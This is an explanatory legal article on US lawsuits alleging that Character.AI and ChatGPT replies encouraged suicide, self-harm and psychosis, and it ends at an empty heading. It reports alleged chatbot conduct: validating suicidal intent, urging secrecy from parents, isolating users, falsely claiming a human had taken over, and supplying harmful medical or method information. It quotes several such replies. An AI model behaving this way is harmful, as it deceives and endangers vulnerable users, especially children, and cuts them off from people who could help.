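# Chatbot replies that encourage suicide or self-harm: how the law separates ordinary error from foreseeable danger

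## The deaths, the lawsuits and the legal ideas they turn on

Since October 2024, families and survivors in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over suicides, suicide attempts and other injuries that they say the chatbots' replies encouraged. The defendants include Character Technologies, which runs the role-play app Character.AI, its business partner Google, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In each case, the court has to separate ordinary error, a wrong or clumsy reply for which the chatbot's maker would not normally be liable, from actionable harm, an injury for which a court can order a remedy. The law on this question is new and consists mostly of plaintiffs' allegations and early rulings by trial judges.

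Two invented replies show the range from ordinary error to foreseeable danger. In one, a user who feels low asks for a helpline, and the chatbot gives a number that went out of service last year. In the other, a fifteen-year-old writes that he is thinking of killing himself and wonders whether to tell his mother. The chatbot answers that she would not understand, that it alone really knows him, and that he should confide only in it. The outdated number is a mistake in directing someone to help, and any directory can go out of date. The second reply discourages a child from seeking help even though his message made the danger plain.

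Still, the legal question depends on more than the wording of a reply. The helpline case would look much worse for the company if it had ignored six months of complaints about the dead number. And the boy's family would still have to show that the reply contributed to an injury.

### How a chatbot comes to write such a reply

The chatbot generated the second reply with a large language model, not from a script written by a programmer. The model takes in the conversation so far, calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from an enormous body of human writing, which includes both advice from crisis counsellors and novels in which jealous lovers demand secrecy. Whether a reply resembles the advice or the novels depends heavily on what the user and the chatbot have already written.

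Developers then train the model on human approval. People compare or rate sample replies, and the training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more probable. This is much of the reason chatbots are polite and useful. It also encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. When a user is in despair, the problem is validation, meaning a reply that affirms what the user feels or believes. A good counsellor might affirm the user's distress by saying "That sounds unbearable", but "You're right, nothing will ever change" affirms the belief behind a wish to die. A rater looking for warmth may reward both replies because both sound warm.

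Some chatbots also store details from earlier sessions and feed them into later ones, so a reply can draw on what a user has confided over months. Developers train models to offer crisis resources, and many also run a safety classifier, software that scores messages for risk, such as signs of self-harm. These safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The model computes each reply from the whole conversation, so hundreds of messages expressing intimacy or shared hopelessness make another similar message more likely. A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss a danger that builds over weeks but isn't apparent in any single message.

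The plaintiffs suing OpenAI centre their case on ChatGPT's design. In their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they allege that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a persistent memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. They say these features, together with availability at all hours, fostered psychological dependency and could take the place of human relationships. OpenAI contests the suits.

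It is also hard to call any particular sentence a design choice. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as saying that in ordinary software a character speaks a line because a person programmed it, whereas developers cannot say precisely why a generative system produces certain words rather than others. But a company can still decide how much its chatbot remembers and how human it sounds, and the suits mostly challenge decisions of that sort.

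### The death of Sewell Setzer

Megan Garcia, of Florida, brought the first of these cases in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. The account below comes from her complaint, as it appears in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). In that order, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took her allegations as true only to decide whether the case could continue.

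Character.AI lets users converse with "Characters" modelled on fictional people, celebrities or professionals. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. According to the complaint, the Characters write with stammers and hesitations, an ellipsis imitates typing, and many Characters insist when asked that they are real people. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He tried various Characters, including one that claimed to be a licensed therapist, but he talked mainly with ones modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were sexual. He told the Character called Daenerys Targaryen that he would keep living so that they could be together again. In the same exchange, it told him to stay faithful and not to entertain the romantic interest of other women.

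The complaint says he became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Character. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the junior varsity basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version of the app. As his mental health and schoolwork declined, his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media.

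On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys Character, promising to come home to her. It asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he fatally injured himself. (The court's order misprints the year of this exchange as 2025; the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* gives the correct date of death, February 2024.)

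Those last messages do not mention death. Out of context, they could be romantic fiction, and a company could say that its software only continued the story. Much of Garcia's complaint therefore concerns the ten months before. She objected to other remarks that Characters had made about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no mechanism for reporting trouble, and did not let users exclude indecent content.

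Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on a conversational model at Google, which declined to release it, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies, and in August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Google replied to the suit that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

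In May 2025 the court allowed nearly all the claims to go forward. It held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, treated the app as a product so far as her claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Two months later it refused the defendants an early appeal, according to the National Law Review.

In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The same defendants settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google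 agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). One of the suits against them concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

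### The suits against OpenAI

With the Character.AI cases settled, the main litigation concerns ChatGPT. It began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". Nolan reported that OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for his death.

More families sued that autumn, and on 14 November 2025 plaintiffs' lawyers asked for eight cases to be coordinated. Five of the eight concern deaths, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The dead are Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). Only Raine and Lacey were minors, so a rule based only on young people's vulnerability would not cover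 most of these deaths, although public argument about chatbots and suicide has focused on children. In the other three cases, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. Four more cases had come in by then, and his order covered twelve, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts related suits before one judge, who can decide common questions once. The claims remain separate, and each family still has to prove its own facts. The petitioners argued that the cases involved the same defendants and even the same version of ChatGPT, that OpenAI would raise the same defences in all of them, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently in a field with hardly any appellate decisions.

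OpenAI supported the petition. Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of the added cases. The order also paused all twelve cases, from the Raine suit, the oldest, to suits only weeks old, until a judge could be appointed to run the coordinated proceeding. In the meantime, it barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

More complaints followed. In June a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into delusion and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). At a hearing in San Francisco on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon rise from about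 two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could stretch over years.

Four more private suits reached the San Francisco court on 14 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness. It alleges that over about three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The group also says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will have fewer other explanations to offer, but ruling out other causes would not prove that ChatGPT caused his death. In two of the other suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months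 of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Tech Justice Law expects its new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

On the same day, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed suits, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples of harm include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. These suits start from what OpenAI told its customers, rather than from the connection between a conversation and a death that a family has to establish.

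As of early December 2026, the coordinated California cases appear to have produced no verdict and no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

### Negligence and strict product liability

Most of the private suits rest on two old theories, and many plead both. Negligence is about conduct. The plaintiff must prove four things, each of them more likely than not:

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming people in the plaintiff's position.
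- **Breach:** the defendant did less than a reasonable company would have done.
- **Causation:** the breach contributed to the injury, and closely enough for the law to assign responsibility, which lawyers call proximate cause.
- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises.

A claim fails if any one of these is missing. In the case of the fifteen-year-old whom the chatbot told to confide only in it, the family might show that the company never tested how its chatbot answers suicidal children, and a jury might well call that careless. But if the boy never read the reply, the carelessness did not cause the harm, and the claim fails. Foreseeability means whether a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. Courts consider it both when deciding whether a duty existed and when deciding whether the cause was closely enough connected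 to the harm.

According to JURIST, strict product liability allows a court to hold a defendant liable without proof of negligence or ill intent. The plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The chatbot suits allege a design defect, a flaw in how the maker planned the product, or a failure to warn users or parents of a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. A defect can also be a fault in one copy, such as a cracked bottle, but that kind matters little here because the complaints concern how ChatGPT or Character.AI works in general.

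Negligence and strict liability call for different evidence. In a negligence case, the company's internal messages and testing schedule are central because they show what it did and how carefully. Under strict liability, a company that took great care can still lose if its product was defective. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, objects to applying strict liability to AI. He argues that courts see the injured person but not all the people the same system helped, so liability without fault may discourage systems that do far more good than harm. This is a good objection to a rule that would make companies pay for every injury connected with a chatbot, but a weaker one to the claims in these suits, because plaintiffs must prove a defect to recover anything under strict product liability.

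The complaints also include claims for wrongful death and violations of consumer protection statutes. A wrongful death claim lets relatives sue over a death caused by negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong, and has no separate standard of fault.

### What an early ruling decides

In the *Garcia* order of May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a case before anyone has gathered evidence. California's state courts call the equivalent a demurrer. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the law could then provide a remedy. But the Florida court noted that a complaint must state a claim that is "plausible on its face", and that a judge need not accept a legal conclusion just because the plaintiff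 has labelled it a fact.

In one of her lesser claims, Garcia argued that Google had unjustly enriched itself through access to her son's personal data. The court assumed that Google had this access and let the claim proceed, but remarked that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, might show that it never did. The weightier parts of the order also rest on assumed facts. The order did not find that the Characters had caused Sewell's death, that the app was defective, or that anyone had been careless.

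The order still helped Garcia. It rejected the argument that her case failed as a matter of law, and it required the defendants to answer the complaint and face discovery. The settlement of January 2026 is poor evidence of who would have won, because a company in that position has reasons to settle that have little to do with liability, such as the cost of the case and the prospect of its internal documents being read to a jury.

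A dismissed claim also doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. Garcia lost only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the court's reasons didn't concern whether the app was dangerous. The court held that none of the alleged conduct was outrageous enough under Florida law, which typically looks for offensive physical contact. It added that the conduct had been directed at Sewell and that his mother had not been present.

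The order has limited weight as precedent because it is one federal trial judge's reading of Florida law and no appeals court has reviewed it. Judges in California may find it persuasive but are free to disagree.

Another early ruling may come from a Florida case about violence towards others. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge sides with her, she can gather evidence, but OpenAI can still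 dispute every fact in her complaint.

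## Sorting what the chatbot said

A court that judges a chatbot's reply has to read the conversation around it. Under California's Evidence Code, when one party puts part of a conversation in evidence, the other may introduce the rest of it on the same subject. The conversations in these cases run for months, and a lawyer can pick out sentences that look blameless or appalling on their own. For example, "That makes complete sense" looks harmless by itself, but Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT wrote it after their son told it when he planned to kill himself.

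### Two readings of the Raine conversations

The parents give their account in the *First Amended Complaint*, the second version of their lawsuit, drafted by their law firm, Edelson PC. Everything in it is an allegation. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and history, and by late autumn he was writing to it about his anxiety. By April 2025, his parents say, he was having more than 300 chats a day, and he died on 11 April.

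Several of the replies they quote concern the people around him. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "Still your friend." After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, it told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. A few minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

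OpenAI answered the suit over Adam's death on 25 November 2025. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, quotes the company's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. They also said he had told it that his recurring suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

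OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Three weeks later, it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed and that the court would decide what became public.

Both accounts could be accurate. The parents don't deny that ChatGPT suggested help, but they say it sometimes added "perfunctory" crisis resources to dangerous information. They also say that when Adam announced he was going to die that night, it answered each message with a gentle suggestion to reach out to someone and then kept talking. They quote one reply that a crisis counsellor could have written, in which ChatGPT told him, "that part of you that hesitates is worth listening to." So the two sides disagree mainly about how much the good replies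 should count, given the others.

Counting replies won't settle that. The 100 directions to help that OpenAI relies on look few next to the 1,275 times the parents allege ChatGPT mentioned suicide, about six times as often as Adam did. But the larger total probably includes many of those directions, since a reply that gives a suicide hotline number presumably counts as a mention. Neither total shows when the referrals came, or whether they became rarer or more urgent as Adam's messages grew more desperate.

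It matters more whether the rest of the conversation was consistent with the referral. Advice to call a hotline loses much of its force if the same chatbot tells a boy that he is wise to keep his pain from his mother. If the transcripts instead show that ChatGPT urged him week after week to tell his parents and lapsed once, the lapse will look much more like ordinary error.

Some single replies can also be read in two ways. ChatGPT advised Adam one evening against opening up to his mother. It added that if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, he and ChatGPT could think through who might be safest, or they could keep it "just here, just us." OpenAI could present the offer as a step towards help. The parents' lawyers call it gatekeeping because it put the chatbot in charge of whom he might tell, and "just here, just us" fits their reading better.

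### The replies that plaintiffs call actionable

Plaintiffs plead general claims and use the chatbot's replies as evidence for them. The Raines plead seven claims. Four are for design defect and failure to warn, each pleaded in both strict liability and negligence. The others are wrongful death, a survival action (a claim that Adam could have brought, which passes to his family) and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Some kinds of reply fit one claim better than another.

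A reply that urges suicide, or makes it look attractive, comes closest to what most people mean by encouragement. The parents of Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT romanticised his suicidal thinking, praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was "ready", including during a four-hour conversation just before he died. On this basis, they claim that OpenAI deliberately aided, advised or encouraged suicide, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods.

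The Shamblins will find it hard to prove that OpenAI "deliberately" encouraged suicide. They say the company purposely designed a chatbot that stayed in conversation with suicidal users, but a court may find that this doesn't show it wanted anyone to die. They also plead negligence and strict liability, neither of which requires an intent to harm. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the lawyers for Mathias Habib's family also list deliberate encouragement among the claims in their group of suits, although the family describes slow philosophical persuasion rather than praise for a plan.

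A chatbot can also encourage suicide more quietly, by affirming a wish to die. Adam Raine wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that they would carry the weight for the rest of their lives, and added, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival." The Raines use this as evidence of a design defect, because they say OpenAI built ChatGPT to validate whatever Adam expressed. The same reply contains a phrase about how powerful his existence was, which sounds like a reason to live when read alone, but in the full sentence it led into praise for wanting to spare others from guilt. The complaint dates this exchange to five days before his death in one place and the day before in another, a discrepancy the transcripts should resolve.

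That reply ended with ChatGPT offering to work with him on a letter to his parents, "Every word." His parents also allege that it gave him technical information about methods of suicide. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida's suit, which relies on the state's law against unfair or deceptive practices, similarly alleges that ChatGPT offered instructions to children considering suicide. Such information is dangerous when it is correct, so a company can't defend it by showing that the model got its facts right. The company can argue that the same facts are in any library, and that argument has some force until the user has said why he wants them.

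Both cases involve replies that discourage a person from seeking help or draw him away from other people. The failure-to-warn theory fits these replies best. The Shamblins say that ChatGPT encouraged their son to isolate himself and that he came to depend on it. They argue that a proper warning about psychological dependency would have made him more sceptical of the chatbot and led him to turn to real people. A jury would have to believe that someone deep in such a relationship would have heeded a notice on a screen. Megan Garcia's case suggests a more practical version of the theory, based on a warning to parents. Her son's therapist did not know about Character.AI, and such a warning might have changed that.

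Some replies misrepresent what the user is talking to. According to the Shamblins, ChatGPT displayed a message saying that it was handing the conversation to a human, but no human was there and the same software kept replying. If that happened, the message was false, and the man reading it might have stopped looking for help because he believed it had arrived. The Shamblins also bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that ChatGPT acted as a therapist and that OpenAI was in effect selling psychotherapy without a licence.

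The hardest category to judge is the reply that carries on as if the user had said nothing alarming, since it may contain no objectionable sentence. Adam's parents say that after he showed ChatGPT an injury from a suicide attempt and wrote that he would do it one of these days, it neither ended the session nor started any emergency procedure. Courts are generally slow to impose liability for failing to help someone, so the plaintiffs describe the failure as a feature of the product. The Shamblins say that safer alternatives were feasible, such as actually ending a conversation about self-harm or escalating a crisis to people who could respond. OpenAI can answer that cutting off a suicidal person leaves him alone at the worst moment.

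### The attorneys general's letter

The most extensive list of harmful replies to children comes from a letter that 42 state attorneys general (2025) sent on 9 December to thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies. They described chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide the relationships from their parents. One chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Others claimed to be real humans who felt abandoned, so that children would stay longer, or suggested that a child had no friends.

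Most of these examples come from a report by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, on Character.AI accounts that were registered to children but operated by adult researchers. The examples are good evidence of what the app would write to a user whose account identified them as a child, but they don't show that any child stopped taking medication because of such replies.

The attorneys general said that their states require companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. On the medication example and similar ones, they pointed out that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. They cited a Maryland law that forbids companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests, and a Vermont law that imposes a duty of care towards children on businesses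 offering online services. They added that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide.

Their legal argument about secrecy is weaker than their practical one. They wrote that a chatbot violates parental rights when it tells children to keep secrets from their parents, and that this is worst when the child is in a mental health crisis. But the Supreme Court decisions they cited for those rights restrain governments, not private companies, and they cited them with the abbreviation lawyers use for support by analogy. Their practical argument, in the same passage, is that secrecy cuts a child off from the adults most likely to help.

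A letter like this states a legal position but is not a ruling. No judge had heard the companies' side, and the attorneys general mostly wrote that the outputs "may" violate the law. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to measures that included stopping chatbots from encouraging self-harm or secrecy from parents in replies to children's accounts. At least five of the states whose attorneys general signed (Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) have since sued OpenAI, so judges may rule on some of these legal theories.

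### Why empathy is not encouragement

In their pleadings, some plaintiffs treat warmth itself as part of the wrong. The Shamblins' claim about unlicensed psychotherapy refers to ChatGPT's "clinical empathy" and open-ended prompting. The Raines object that ChatGPT responded to Adam with empathy and asked open-ended questions without judging him. Taken literally, these objections would also apply to much of what crisis counsellors do.

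The clinical evidence supports the counsellors. In *Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes in Telephone Crisis Intervention?*, Mishara and colleagues (2007) analysed 1,431 crisis calls that researchers had silently listened to at 14 American helplines. Callers tended to end the call in a better state when the helper had shown empathy and respect, and when the two had worked together on the caller's problem. Active listening, in which the helper mostly reflects back what the caller has said, was not associated with better outcomes. The study was observational, so perhaps some callers were simply easier both to warm to and to help. Still, it suggests that empathy is useful and that merely echoing a person in despair is not enough.

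Research has found little sign that asking directly about suicide plants the idea, though many people fear it will. Gould and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half the students answered a survey that included questions about suicidal thoughts, and the other half answered one without them. When all the students were asked those questions two days later, the ones who had already answered them were no more distressed and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others. Among students with depression or a past suicide attempt, those who had been asked earlier seemed, if anything, a little better off. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* and found none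 with a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

These studies give a company good grounds for letting its model ask "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" and respond kindly to the answer, but not for what the model writes later in the conversation. None of them involved a chatbot or thousands of messages over several months.

Empathy becomes encouragement when a reply goes beyond acknowledging a person's pain and supports the conclusion he has drawn from it. In the reply about the part of Adam that hesitated, ChatGPT acknowledged his pain and then pointed to whatever was keeping him alive. The reply about not owing anyone survival also acknowledged his pain, but it then gave him a reason to discount the people who would grieve. A company therefore can't defend a reply by saying it sounded caring.

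### False facts, stale referrals and stiff refusals

Replies at the ordinary-error end are wrong or useless but don't push anyone towards harm. A chatbot may invent a fact, give a helpline number that is out of service, or answer a sad message with a curt statement that it can't discuss the subject. Such a refusal may leave a lonely person feeling worse, and it is poor design if it doesn't suggest where to turn. But the Raines regard it as the safer failure. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to keep the conversation going.

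American courts have been reluctant to award damages for mistaken information, even when the mistake nearly killed someone. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants, and they sued the American publisher, saying the book described the deadliest species incorrectly. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court applying California law ruled for the publisher (Sneed, 1991).

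He rejected strict liability because product liability law deals with tangible things, and although a book's paper and print may be a product, its ideas are not. He also reasoned that authors would hesitate to write about bee-keeping or tree-felling if they had to pay for every injury even when they were not at fault. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The publisher also did not have to print a warning, since it could not know what to warn about without investigating.

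The plaintiffs in that case lost, even though their injuries were severe and anyone could have foreseen that a mistake in a guide to edible mushrooms might poison a reader. So a plaintiff in California who shows only that a chatbot stated something false, and that someone was hurt by relying on it, faces a real obstacle.

OpenAI's position differs from the publisher's, though, in ways that may matter. Putnam bought finished copies of the book from a British firm and neither wrote nor edited it. OpenAI trained the model that composes each reply, and each reply responds to one reader and may take that reader's circumstances into account. Sneed also left room for exceptions. He accepted that aeronautical charts count as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass, and he suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also count.

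He also declined to apply a California case, *Weirum v. RKO General*, in which a radio station's live updates urged teenagers to chase a travelling disc jockey by car. Two of them caused a fatal crash, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. He wrote that a publisher does nothing like that. A chatbot that urges on a particular user, minute by minute, is arguably closer to the radio station than to the mushroom guide.

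*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him before trial in May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the ruling at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

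The court gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself:

- **No statement of fact.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen repeated disclaimers, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it. He established within 90 minutes that it was false.
- **No fault.** Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this would make a developer pay for every error, however much care it took, which is strict liability under another name. Since he was a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", roughly that OpenAI knew the statement was false or didn't care, and he could not.
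- **No damage.** Walters admitted that the statement had cost him nothing.

The first reason applies poorly to conversations about suicide. Riehl could follow a disclaimer's advice to check the chatbot's replies by finding out whether a lawsuit named Walters, but a sixteen-year-old has nowhere to look up whether it is wise to keep his pain from his mother. The second reason is more useful to OpenAI. The suicide plaintiffs can't win a negligence case merely by showing that the company knew its model sometimes wrote bad replies. They need evidence about this particular danger and the precautions a careful developer would have taken.

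Goldman thinks the suit was so weak that we can draw only limited lessons from the ruling. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the real test to come when people rely on false replies and are harmed. She is writing about reputational harm, but her point applies at least as well to injuries to health.

Ordinary errors can still count against a company under laws against deception. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also accuse it of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable", and that the states' examples of harm include poor tax advice. People normally cannot recover damages merely because a chatbot got a tax deduction wrong, but in a deception case the mistake helps to show that the advertising was untrue.

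### A borderline case: the pastor's blood clots

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. (His case is unrelated to the mushroom case, despite the name.) According to Small (2026), in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, he had asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells that once made him stop mid-sermon. Over time it stopped recommending that he see a doctor, and it told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous" and that God had not designed his body to keep failing. He spent weeks in a recliner and then entered hospital in July 2025 with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* adds the allegation that ChatGPT had advised him to stay largely immobile.

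Quartz (2026) reports eight claims in the suit, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation and wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, a service that invites users to upload their medical records. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

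Winters alleges that ChatGPT's replies concerned his own symptoms, continued as he got worse, and appealed to his faith. If it had only once given the wrong cause for a dizzy spell, his case would resemble the mushroom guide case. One of his lawyers, Meetali Jain, says that ChatGPT puts itself "as a wedge" between users and the people they know. Winters also says that he acted on what ChatGPT told him, whereas Riehl never believed the accusation against Walters.

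Other facts favour OpenAI. Winters is an adult, and he was trying to get well. Dizziness is usually harmless, so his messages gave far less warning of serious danger than a message about suicide does. OpenAI can also cite its disclaimers, which helped it in Georgia. The most damaging allegation is that the model stopped advising him to see a doctor while his symptoms persisted. No developer can promise a correct diagnosis by chat, but it is not obvious why the model should have stopped giving that advice. If the transcripts confirm this allegation, his case is closer to the suicide suits than to the mushroom guide.

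Two other suits fall in the same middle ground. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, says ChatGPT recommended a particular mixture of substances to him on the day he overdosed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. It is hard to classify such a schedule as an idea in a book, because it would be written for one patient.

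### What moves a reply along the scale

The cases suggest several features that separate a bad reply from an actionable one, but no court has adopted a list of them. Some features carry more weight than others.

Directness is the easiest feature to see. The Shamblins allege that a chatbot repeatedly asked a suicidal man whether he was ready, which leaves little to interpret. The Daenerys Character's last message to Sewell Setzer was far less direct, but earlier messages can give such a message a meaning that its words alone lack.

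A single dreadful reply may be a fluke, because any model will occasionally produce one, however careful its developer. If the same kind of reply recurs over weeks, it begins to look like the way the product normally behaves, and measured failure rates can then show how common it is among other users. Repetition isn't essential, though, because a single message falsely saying that a human has taken over the conversation could be enough if a person in danger relied on it.

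Personalisation most clearly separates a chatbot from the mushroom guide. The guide's publisher could not know who was reading, or why. ChatGPT's remark that Adam's brother had met only part of him drew on what Adam had confided over months, and would have meant nothing to anyone else. A reply tailored to one person's fears is likely to persuade that person more, and is harder for a company to describe as general information.

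The user's age changes both the effect of a reply and what a company should expect. Telling an adult that he needn't inform his parents is usually unremarkable, but a child depends on his parents to notice trouble and act on it, so the same advice removes much of his protection. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16, which would make it difficult for OpenAI to say it had no reason to treat him as a minor. Zane Shamblin was 23, but an adult who says he is about to kill himself gives as clear a warning as a teenager who says the same.

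That warning, the disclosed intent, can completely change what a sentence means. "Let's keep this between us" is harmless in a conversation about a surprise party but very dangerous in one about a plan to die. Once a user has given that warning, the company also loses its best excuse for a borderline reply, that nobody could have guessed what the user meant. Winters never gave ChatGPT such a warning, which is the main reason his case is harder than the Raines'.

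Replies that interfere with rescue probably deserve the most weight, at least when the user has already disclosed an intent to die. Suicidal people are often ambivalent, and someone who learns of an attempt in time can interrupt it. According to his parents, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave something where his family would find it so that someone would stop him.

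## Deciding whether the harm was foreseeable

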